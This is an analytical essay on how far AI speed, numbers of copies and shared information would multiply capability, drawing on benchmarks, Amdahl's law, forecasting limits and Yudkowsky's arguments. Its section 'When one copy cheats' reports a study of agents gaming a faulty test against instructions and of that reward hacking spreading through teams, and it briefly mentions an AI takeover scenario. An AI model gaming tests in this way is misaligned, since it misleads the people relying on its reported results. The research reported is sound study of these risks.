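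With the models set to reason at length, freezing the clock raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 5 completed from 14% to 70%, and the share that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed from 24% to 70%. Tang and colleagues also found that longer reasoning helped all six models they compared when the clock was frozen, but had mixed effects when it ran. They chose tasks in which delay causes failure, so these gains are probably near the upper end of what speed can do for today's models. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash still each failed 30% of the tasks with unlimited time to think. Another model, Jev 1.13, usually responded in under a second, but succeeded on all three attempts in only 8% of the tasks.

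### Returns on speed

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that what mainly separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh is time, meaning the chance for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Yudkowsky calls this quality "serial causal depth" and thinks it explains why Intel, the chip maker, doesn't simply hire twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast.

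Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, although billions may happen in parallel. Computers can perform far more steps in sequence. Yudkowsky imagines people talking without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds. They would make about a trillion remarks, while an ordinary processor of 2013 could perform about a hundred trillion operations in a day. The comparison overstates the processor's advantage, since a remark can contain an idea and an operation might be only a single multiplication.

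How much a field would gain from faster thinkers depends on what limits its progress. Theoretical mathematics moves about as fast as mathematicians can think, so any speed-up would help. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might only be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Yudkowsky suggests finding out what limits a field by checking whether its laboratories close at night. Observatories and particle accelerators schedule every minute, but in most laboratories the equipment stands idle while the researchers sleep. He infers that in most fields the researchers' thinking is the bottleneck.

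This is good evidence for small speed-ups only. A laboratory open for 40 hours a week is idle for the other 128, so faster researchers could get about four times as much use out of the same equipment. After that, they would have to queue like the astronomers. They could still plan better experiments or buy more equipment, and Yudkowsky expects more investment in faster instruments once instruments become the bottleneck. But he accepts that building instruments takes much longer than rewriting a program, and that this could hold a fast AI back for a while.

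Yudkowsky thinks people who make this objection should picture the fast mind as a whole civilisation in a locked box, with slow internet access, getting all it can out of every piece of data and looking for the quickest way to obtain better tools. They often picture a blind spirit in the box instead. In a joking footnote, an AI that took over the world in four days complains of having waited twenty thousand years of its own time for some proteins to arrive. This implies a speed-up of nearly two million, but the wait lasted only a few days for everybody else, which may leave humans very little time to respond.

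Yudkowsky still did not expect an AI's abilities to grow mainly through faster hardware. The serial speed of chips had hardly increased since 2004, and he thought better algorithms would matter more, partly because they could reduce the number of steps a thought requires. He was more interested in when AI would begin to act faster than people can react. Individuals need seconds or minutes, and governments need weeks or months. At 10,000 times human speed, an AI would have about 820 years of thinking time while a government deliberated for a month. Even at 100 times, the top of Amodei's range, it would have more than eight years, which is longer than most governments stay in office.

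### How fast AI systems work in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known figures about AI and time, called "time horizons". A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limits that a time horizon describes the amount of human labour that the AI can replace. A time horizon of ten hours therefore refers to tasks that take a person ten hours, and does not mean, as people sometimes assume, that the AI can work alone for that long. Time horizons also do not measure speed, because two models can have the same time horizon even if one needs an hour for such a task and the other needs forty.

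METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they succeed at, which are mostly in software. The agents write code more quickly, and they take fewer actions because they look up less and often get a program right on the first attempt. METR gives only this rough comparison, not exact times, because the times vary with the company that runs the model and how the tester sets up the agent.

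*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) has more exact figures for a range of occupations. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time than human workers, making them about 8.5 times faster. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, or roughly one for every 28 a person took, so each action must have taken an agent about three times as long on average as it took a person. The agents finished sooner because they found shorter ways to do the work, which has little to do with fast hardware.

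On tasks without such shortcuts, agents can be slower than people. *ClawBench* (2026) compares the two on 153 everyday online tasks. The median time was 266 seconds for people and 593 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and the model's successful attempts took longer than its failures. In the games that Tang and colleagues used, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while agents acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded in 72% of attempts and the best agent in about 32%. On web tasks with deadlines, however, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and people 7%, probably because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules.

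The largest of these measured advantages is 8.5 times, which is a little below Amodei's range of 10 to 100 and less than a thousandth of the transistor argument's factor. The comparison is from 2025, and newer models may do better. Nobody in these studies was trying to make a model run as fast as possible.

Speed also gives a mind spare time, and the thought experiment assumes the mind will use it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for anywhere from about a minute to 60 hours. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long, but Claude Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long, because it usually stopped when it considered the task finished. Fable used much more of the extra time on open-ended tasks, which always left something to improve. Astra usually ran for about as long as they asked, but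 in 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, it appeared to finish early and then waited until the time was up.

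## Numbers: what millions of cooperating copies would add

Fifty million geniuses could work on many problems at once, but they could not solve any one problem fifty million times sooner, because some steps have to wait for others and copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things. The value of a large population therefore depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel and how much the members differ.

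### How many copies could run at once

A human expert takes decades to raise and train, while a new copy of an AI model needs only a computer to run on. We can estimate the number of copies by dividing the available computing power by the amount one copy uses, though the amount one copy uses is hard to determine.

The crudest method assumes that a copy uses as much computing power as a human brain. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, shows how this works for one company in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025). OpenAI had enough chips for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day, and a brain may need about 10¹⁵ operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the number of copies is

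10²⁵ ÷ (86,400 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 116,000.

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000, and its own estimate is about 500 times higher. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, and an AI model may need far more or far less to do the same job.

A better method starts from what existing models use. Memory chips are the main limit on how many AI processors manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, begin with the memory they expect factories to ship from 2025 to 2027. They estimate how many leading processors this memory could supply, then multiply by the number of agents each processor can run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a top model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page summarises the result as 33 to 171 million agents.

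Agents can work through nights and weekends, so they would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion copies of a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Companies may not find work for them all. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But even if the leading developers' revenues kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

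Amodei's 50 million geniuses fall inside this range, but the comparison makes his scenario look better supported than it is. Li and Bye count copies of today's models and use three years of the whole industry's chips, while Amodei imagines a single country in which every member is much more capable than a Nobel Prize winner.

These counts also go out of date quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth in the capacity to run agents with growth of only 2.6 times in raw computing power. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains from better chips (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), and round the result down to 10. Ten years of such growth would give a factor of ten billion, enough to replace each copy running today with more copies than there are people. If spending stopped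 growing, the factor would still be about a million. However, they warn that more advanced models might each need much more computing power. The result therefore counts copies of today's models, and the number of superintelligences could be far smaller.

A company can also use its computing power to run each copy faster. The *Compute Forecast* for the scenario *AI 2027* predicted that, by the end of 2027, a leading company would be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. In one year they would do 50 million person-years of thinking, as much as 50 million copies at human speed, but the two populations would not be equally useful.

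### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days. Five days of the work must be done in sequence, and any number of workers can share the other 95. A million workers would finish the shared part in about eight seconds, but the project would still take five days.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about processors in 1967. If *s* is the serial share of the work and *N* is the number of workers, then

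speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

With *s* at 5%, a million copies finish a project just under 20 times faster than one copy. The first twenty copies provide over half of that speed-up, and the last 999,000 add almost nothing. The table gives the speed-up for three kinds of project.

| Number of copies | Half the work is serial | 5% is serial | 0.1% is serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
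| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 999 |

Making each copy faster speeds up the whole project, including the serial steps that adding copies cannot shorten. On a project that is 5% serial, a million copies at 50 times human speed would finish about 1,000 times faster than one person, while 50 million copies at human speed would finish 20 times faster. This assumes that all the work is thinking, with no waiting for experiments.

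The formula applies to a single project of fixed size. A population with a million unrelated projects could give one to each member and finish them all in the time one takes. Amodei's country could therefore work on every disease at once, even if it could not cure any particular disease very quickly. But the formula also leaves out the time workers spend coordinating. A million copies form nearly 500 billion pairs, so they could not all consult one another, and someone would have to decide which ones need to talk to each other.

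### Taking turns

A mind that thinks ten times faster than a person can do the work of ten people in the same time by doing each person's share in turn. Ten people cannot always match the fast mind, because some work cannot be divided among them. If that is true of 5% of a project, they finish it 6.9 times as fast as one person would, while the fast mind finishes it 10 times as fast. *Superintelligence 5* points out that the group also has to spend time communicating.

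The guide considers one possible exception, that a group may contain people with different knowledge and approaches. It replies that a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This seems to dismiss the exception too quickly. People who have just written a plan are usually poor judges of it, which is one reason writers have editors. A machine might avoid this by restarting from an earlier saved state, but it would still be limited to the approaches one mind can think of.

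Large organisations are also slow compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company may have needed months or years to develop the procedures that put the employee there. Similarly, each member of a civilisation of fast minds might think at 10,000 times human speed while the civilisation as a whole took much longer to change its plans.

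### Kasparov versus the World

Nobody has staged a match between the world's grandmasters and AlphaZero, but in 1999 Kasparov played one game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, a fifth strong player advised it, and the team chose each move by majority vote, typically with about 5,000 people voting. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and later said he had never put so much effort into anything.

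Yudkowsky thinks pooling clearly helped, because the team played far better than its best individual members. But it still lost to one person. By his count, the voters on a typical move had about 10¹⁸ synapses (connections between neurons) among them, against Kasparov's 10¹⁴. He blames the loss partly on how little people can convey through speech. A player who had studied a position carefully could not copy that understanding into a hundred teammates, have each of them explore a slightly different continuation, and then merge the results. Players could only describe their ideas and argue about them. The team's best player also could not pass on their skill to the rest, the way copies of an AI could.

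Kasparov was reading the team's online forum during the game, while the team had no access to his thoughts. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that this substantially weakens the game as evidence. Majority voting also wastes good analysis, because the best move wins only if most voters recognise it.

A team of 5,000 Kasparovs would not have this problem, because every voter would be strong. But they would probably agree on most moves, so voting would add little, and any gain would have to come from dividing up the analysis. The game is therefore better evidence about pooling players of unequal strength than about copying one strong player.

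### Returns on population

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "returns on population" to mean how much more a group achieves as it grows. In science, these returns seem very poor to him. There were far more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, yet he sees no more change in the later period. An extra decade seems to help science much more than extra people do. He admits he knows only a handful of fields well enough to judge.

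The reason matters for predicting what AI copies could do. If problems become harder as fast as fields add researchers, or if important discoveries must build on one another and the best people are already working on the next ones, AI researchers would face the same limits as humans.

But Yudkowsky thinks the main causes are human. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new theory is accepted only when its opponents die, and adding young scientists does not make old ones retire sooner. Yudkowsky also suggests that an organisation may have room for only one to five "heroes", and that other talented people stop trying once they see those roles are filled. This could explain why a ten-person startup often seems as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand, although he does not find the idea especially plausible. Governments also know how to produce more PhDs, but perhaps not more good scientists.

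AI copies would avoid some of this waste because they would not need years of schooling and could work around the clock. Yudkowsky illustrates how much room there is for improvement by noting that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than average. Seven billion human brains therefore contain enough hardware for seven billion von Neumanns who can read one another's minds, and our civilisation achieves much less than they would. This is a good argument that people use their brains inefficiently, but it does not establish how much of the loss comes from working in groups.

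In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant used four lists of significant advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The participant concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, because the scientific community cannot absorb what they find. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, disagreed, saying that the experiments that won a Nobel Prize for graphene were fairly simple and each later one was harder than the last. The researcher also asked whether science would keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. That seems very unlikely, so the number of scientists must make some difference. Another participant pointed out that several explanations fit the same historical record, and this kind of evidence probably can't show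 which is right.

The economist Phil Trammell (2026) explains why research differs from manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles its staff and equipment can make twice as many robots by doing everything twice, but a laboratory gains nothing by making the same discovery twice. Trammell argues that a research project can use extra people only if it can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

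Trammell calls the means of dividing and recombining work "parallelization technology". An accurate factory simulator, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once instead of waiting for the real production line. In his model, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology. Standard models of economic growth leave out the second limit and assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. This assumption may have done little harm in the past, when researchers were usually the scarcer of the two, but it could badly mislead forecasters if AI makes researchers plentiful.

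Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, partly because new copies can start with everything their colleagues know and will not leave to found rival companies. But he still expects a limit, though a higher one, on how many can usefully work together. Beyond that limit, more researchers would help only as fast as the tools for coordinating them improved. Better tools would reduce *s* in Amdahl's law, but someone has to invent them first.

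### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the most famous problems in mathematics is whether a smooth flow can ever develop infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent running nonstop.

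If the project needed most of that work, the agents must have been able to do most of it in parallel. But many agents may have spent the 88 hours on ideas that led nowhere, and we cannot tell from one run whether 1,000 agents would have taken ten times as long or hardly any longer.

Mathematics suits large teams, because a computer can check a finished proof. If 9,999 agents fail and one succeeds, the failures cost only computing time. For example, if each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

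1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A team designing an economic policy has no such check. Its members might produce one excellent plan among 10,000 and never find out which it was.

The origin of the main idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the run is good evidence that many agents can carry out a difficult plan quickly, but weaker evidence that they can think of one.

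Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, argues that extra agents mostly add speed. In his reading of the experiments so far, teams solve many problems faster than single agents do, but their advantage on harder problems grows very slowly with team size and may stop growing. He cites OpenAI figures in which tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, each doubling of tokens goes with about 7% more experiments. This suggests that something other than AI labour limited the number of experiments, perhaps a shortage of chips. The extra tokens may still have been useful for other work or for designing better experiments.

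The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence that numbers can help even on the hardest problems. It fits the narrower claim that they help most when many agents can explore separately and a machine can check the results. Naam himself says there is less experimental data than he would like. Trammell thinks hardly anyone has studied the question, and proposes giving progressively larger teams of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Experimenters could then see at what size the agents begin to duplicate one another's work.

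### Shared mistakes

The sceptical essay *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) questions the common expectation that AI agents will become more intelligent together because humans do. It argues that groups can also become collectively stupid. Copies of one model are especially at risk because they have so much in common.

Suppose that *N* equally accurate copies each estimate the same quantity, and we take the average. If their errors are independent, the average gets steadily better as *N* grows. But if the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then the average is only as good as the average of

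1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

independent estimates. This is Amdahl's formula with *r* in place of *s*. At a correlation of 5%, a million copies are worth 20 independent opinions. At 50%, they are worth two.

Copies of a model do not always give the same answer, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. Averaging their answers can remove errors that come from this randomness, but not a false belief that the model picked up in training, since every copy has it. Copies that check one another's work tend to miss the same errors, and their agreement may make a wrong answer look more reliable than it is.

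Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred of them might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Bohr disagreed with Einstein about the foundations of the theory, and another Einstein would have been less likely to. But Trammell thinks the problem is temporary, because developers can change an artificial network much more easily than anyone can change a brain. He expects that AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones, though this would take deliberate effort and give up some of the advantage of copying the single best model.

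### When one copy cheats

Copies can also lead one another to behave badly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and failed correct code. An agent could submit honest code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code designed to pass the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

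Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of each member's earlier work. Only 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, but agents also began cheating without an example. A third of them did so in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone also cheated.

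In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. According to Vaid, agents seem to treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and a teammate's cheat also shows them a method that works. The second explanation would explain why agents copy a cheat even after a reviewer has rejected it.

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Because copies are similar, a population of them can be reliably honest or reliably dishonest, so whoever chooses the model takes a larger risk than someone hiring the same number of people.

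Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on the same OpenAI model, to see how far one cheat could spread. Each agent could see six neighbours' previous work, but none of it was marked as accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

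Warnings reduced cheating. When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning reduced this to 12 agents, and a second reduced it to 2. But a warning was much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, and 82% of agents then cheated despite it.

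All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so cheating may spread more slowly in work where the shortcut is less obvious. The cheating also did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

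## What "perfectly informed" can mean

Vaid's agents could see little besides one another's earlier work. People who imagine a civilisation of fast minds usually assume that its members know much more, and sometimes call them perfectly informed. This can mean that they know everything people have recorded, that they all immediately know whatever any of them learns, or that they draw every conclusion the available evidence supports.

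### A new disease in a port city

Suppose an unknown respiratory disease appears in a port city, and a research team has to find out how it spreads and how to treat it. If the team knew everything on record, it would start with every paper on related viruses, every hospital note, and the results of failed drug trials that companies never published. It would avoid repeating other people's mistakes, and could probably pick the best existing drugs to test on the first day. But most of these records describe other diseases. If nobody had yet measured how long patients with the new disease stay infectious, the team would still have to measure it.

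If members also immediately shared everything they learned, all of them could use each new observation. When one hospital found that a drug was damaging patients' kidneys, every other hospital would stop using it within the hour, instead of weeks later when a report came out. Sharing this quickly helps most when many members are observing different things.

Drawing every conclusion would let the team find answers in the data that nobody has noticed. It might use the dates and addresses of the first 200 cases to work out where the outbreak began and whether people pass the disease on before they feel ill. There is a theoretical limit to how much anyone can infer from a given amount of data, so some questions would stay open. If two drugs look equally good on all the evidence, someone has to give them to patients to find out whether one works better.

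The assumption that a mind draws every conclusion from its evidence is also far stronger than it sounds. In RSA, a common form of encryption, the public key includes a very large number, and anyone who finds its two prime factors can work out the private key. A mind that drew every conclusion from public evidence would know all these private keys, along with the answer to every mathematical question that has a proof. Genewein and colleagues list the limits of computation among the constraints on any superintelligence, so no real civilisation could be perfectly informed in this sense.

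### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Even complete records would leave out much of what people know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued this in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* to explain why a central planner could not run an economy well. He meant knowledge of particular times and places, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is idle. Almost everyone has some such knowledge that nobody else has, and it rarely gets into statistics. In the port city, a nurse may know which ventilator tends to jam, and a harbour official may know which crews share lodgings.

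People record far more today than they did in 1945, and satellites now track most large ships. But people often don't realise they know something useful until a particular problem comes up, so no survey could collect all such knowledge in advance. A civilisation with members in every hospital and harbour could pick up much of it as it went along, whereas Amodei's geniuses live in a datacenter and would have to ask people for it.

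### What copies of an AI can share

People can pass on what they know only by describing or demonstrating it. Copies of an AI model can also share their weights, memory states and learning signals.

Training a model adjusts numbers called weights, which store most of what the model learns. Anyone who copies the weights gets a second model with all the first one's training. A connection that carries 100 billion bits a second can send a model with a trillion one-byte weights in 80 seconds.

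A memory state holds what a model has computed about the text it is reading. For each token, the model stores a set of numbers that it uses when producing later tokens. A second copy of the model that receives these numbers can continue as if it had read the text itself.

Learning signals are the changes to the weights that would have improved a model's answers. During training, many copies can work on different examples, and the developer averages their changes and applies the result to all of them. Each copy then benefits from the examples the others worked on. Copies can also replay recordings of each other's experience, but Genewein and colleagues warn that watching is not always enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, if a doctor gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients and never recorded why, a copy studying the records might conclude that the drug was deadly.

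Developers usually freeze a model's weights after training, so copies running in 2026 do not learn together in this way. A copy that discovers something can write it down for others to read, and the developer can use the notes to train a later model. Agents also mostly talk to each other in text. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) describes this as a bottleneck, partly because the receiver has to process each message before it can respond.

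Researchers are now trying to send memory states instead. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a system in which four copies of one model work in sequence. The first three reason without producing any words, each passing on everything it inherited plus its own additions, and the fourth writes the answer.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) reports that, on 65 questions, a small model's agents gave exactly the right answer 34% of the time when they shared memory states, compared with 23% when they exchanged text. Sharing memory states also took slightly less time, an estimated 2.4 seconds instead of 3.0. But it required transferring an average of 279 megabytes, about as much as 500 novels in plain text. Moving that much data is easy within one building, but it would be difficult for millions of agents spread around the world.

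*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes another experiment, in which one agent combined the memory states of two others that had each read different documents. It answered more accurately than when the others sent it text, and even than when it received all the documents itself. Sharing is harder between different models because each stores its memory in its own format. Khare got round this with a simple method for blending two models' memory states, and the receiving model started its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text.

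A receiver can give better answers without having understood what it was sent, so *Draft-KV* (2026) examines whether accuracy depends on which memory state arrives. If the receiver did equally well with a memory state from an unrelated question, the improvement would have come from something other than shared knowledge.

Even with faster channels, members would not have time to absorb everything the others learned. Suppose that each of Amodei's 50 million geniuses learns one useful thing a day, and that each item takes one second to absorb. A member would need 50 million seconds, or about 19 months, to take in one day's news. Even at 100 times human speed, this would take nearly six calendar days. In practice, members could look up anything anyone had learned, but they would have to know what to look for.

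Hayek thought that markets deal with this problem through prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Genewein and colleagues think AI collectives might also use prices, but could perhaps be more centrally controlled than human organisations, because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. They also report the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has been good for human thought, because people can say so little that they have had to form compact ideas about the world and each other. Minds that can send each other everything they know may have less need to work out which parts matter.

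### Unobserved facts and secrets

Some facts are missing from every record and every member's memory, and can't be inferred from anything known. If no pregnant woman or animal has taken a new drug, nobody will know whether it harms unborn children until someone runs a test and waits for the result.

Other people's secrets are a less clear case, because evidence sometimes reveals them. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites software that used people's Facebook "likes" to describe their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. A cleverer mind could presumably learn more from the same data. But if a minister has privately decided to close the port on Friday and has behaved normally since, there may be no evidence from which to infer the decision.

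### Forty more days of weather

In a chaotic system, differences too small for anyone to measure grow until they determine what happens. The weather is the best-known example. Suppose that the errors in a forecast double every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once they reach a certain size. If the starting measurements were a million times finer, the errors would need about 20 more doublings to reach that size, so the forecast would stay useful for an extra

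2 × log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 40 days.

Another millionfold improvement would add only 40 more days. Forecasting a year ahead would take about nine successive improvements of that size, which no instrument could achieve.

Even 40 days is too optimistic for real weather. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about a single cloud might double within hours, while a mistake about a large storm takes days, and errors in small features eventually spread to the large ones. Finer measurements therefore remove errors that would have grown quickly anyway, and each improvement gains less time than the last. If the first halving of the errors added two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, then a millionfold improvement would add

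2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … ≈ 4 days,

and no amount of further precision would add more than a few seconds.

The figures in this sum are invented, but physics-based weather models show the same pattern. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two such models with starting errors of different sizes. The smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further brought less and less benefit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) cite an estimate that starting errors ten times smaller than today's would make forecasts useful for about 15 days outside the tropics.

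AI weather models now beat the best physics-based ones on many measures, yet small errors do not grow unusually fast in them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is because the models learn from data that leave out small, fast events. The models pick up the average effect of these events on large weather systems without tracking each one. In a version of the Pangu-Weather model that moves forward one hour at a time, small errors grew much faster than in the version that moves a day at a time, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up. But the researchers found a similar pattern in a simplified artificial system, where models trained on every detail made errors about seven times larger than models trained on only the slow, large-scale part, which suggests that more information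 can make a forecaster worse.

The usual limit of about two weeks for weather forecasts is not certain either. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days, and note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes. They took 732 forecasts from 2020 and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast, an AI weather model, came as close as possible to what had happened. This reduced errors at ten days by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs some skill remained after 33 days. The same adjustments reduced errors by at most 21% in a different model, so many of them were probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults. The experiment suggests that good month-long forecasts may be possible in principle, but it doesn't show how to make one in advance, because Vonich and Hakim needed to know the outcome to find the right starting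 conditions.

### Room above human forecasters

Lawrence and other critics think unpredictability limits how useful extra intelligence can be. Looking further ahead means considering exponentially more possibilities, and small errors in the forecaster's model of the world build up until the prediction is no longer useful. Beyond some point, they argue, a smarter mind would have little advantage over a human one.

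Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and it would be a strange coincidence if these constraints stopped us just where more intelligence would no longer be useful. People also tend to imagine a situation in terms of about three causes and six steps, while computer models can include thousands of variables.

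Sotala's best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events. The best of them, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. They also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information, so drawing better conclusions from public evidence apparently helped more than having that access.

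This shows that the average forecaster is far from the limit, but not that the best ones are, and it covers only questions about the next year or so. In an earlier study of long-term political forecasts, experts did no better than newspaper readers. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how anyone could have predicted the twentieth century when so much of it depended on whether three fertilised eggs became Hitler, Stalin and Mao or three girls. A civilisation of fast minds might triple the superforecasters' range to 900 days, which would be extremely valuable, and still know very little about politics fifty years from now.

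In the 2016 draft, Sotala concluded that limits on prediction hardly restrict AI in practice, and that a takeover within days or weeks remained plausible. In the revised manuscript, Sotala concludes more cautiously that AI could substantially outperform humans in many fields, and that nobody can rule out its gaining significant real-world abilities fairly quickly. The evidence supports the revised conclusion better.

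A small advantage in prediction can still be decisive if it applies repeatedly. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a chess program that wins 94% of its games against the best human player and would therefore win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Sotala points out that good players win by responding to each new position better than their opponents do, rather than by planning a whole game in advance.

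People who can intervene in a process can sometimes control it without a long forecast. The physicist Freeman Dyson summed up a lecture by von Neumann as a plan to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Nobody can say which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will be leaning in a minute, but most people can keep it upright with small, quick corrections. A team in the port city might likewise contain the disease by testing people every day and isolating those infected, even if it has no idea where the disease will be in six months.

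## How much can be deduced from little evidence

A mind that drew every conclusion its evidence supports would need less evidence than people do to reach them. Much of the debate about how much less has centred on Yudkowsky's remark that a superintelligence could get to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from a falling apple. People have since run related tests, on themselves by decoding mysterious files, and on AI models trained only on old books.

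### Three frames of an apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a falling apple through a webcam. It gives every hypothesis a probability and adjusts it as evidence comes in. He writes that by the third frame it would have thought of general relativity and put it "under direct consideration", though it might still favour Newton's mechanics. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass.

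Yudkowsky's reason is that general relativity is not very complicated. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces as pure mathematics in the 1850s, about sixty years before Einstein finished the theory that uses it. Yudkowsky thinks a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 would also come up with general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame.

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts to fall at the first frame. By the third frame it has fallen

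½ × 9.8 × (2/30)² ≈ 0.022 metres,

or about 2.2 centimetres. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so an observer would need a fourth frame to check that the acceleration is steady.

For an apple near the ground, the predictions of general relativity differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of 2.2 centimetres, the difference is less than a quarter of the width of a hydrogen atom, and at least 45 million times smaller than a pixel that covers a millimetre. Even a perfect camera would not show which theory is correct, because an observer who does not know the Earth's mass could explain the same fall with Newton's theory and a very slightly heavier Earth.

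The video therefore gives no grounds for preferring Einstein's theory to Newton's. Yudkowsky claims only that a superintelligence would think of Einstein's theory, which is much easier than having good reason to believe it.

### What one bit can rule out

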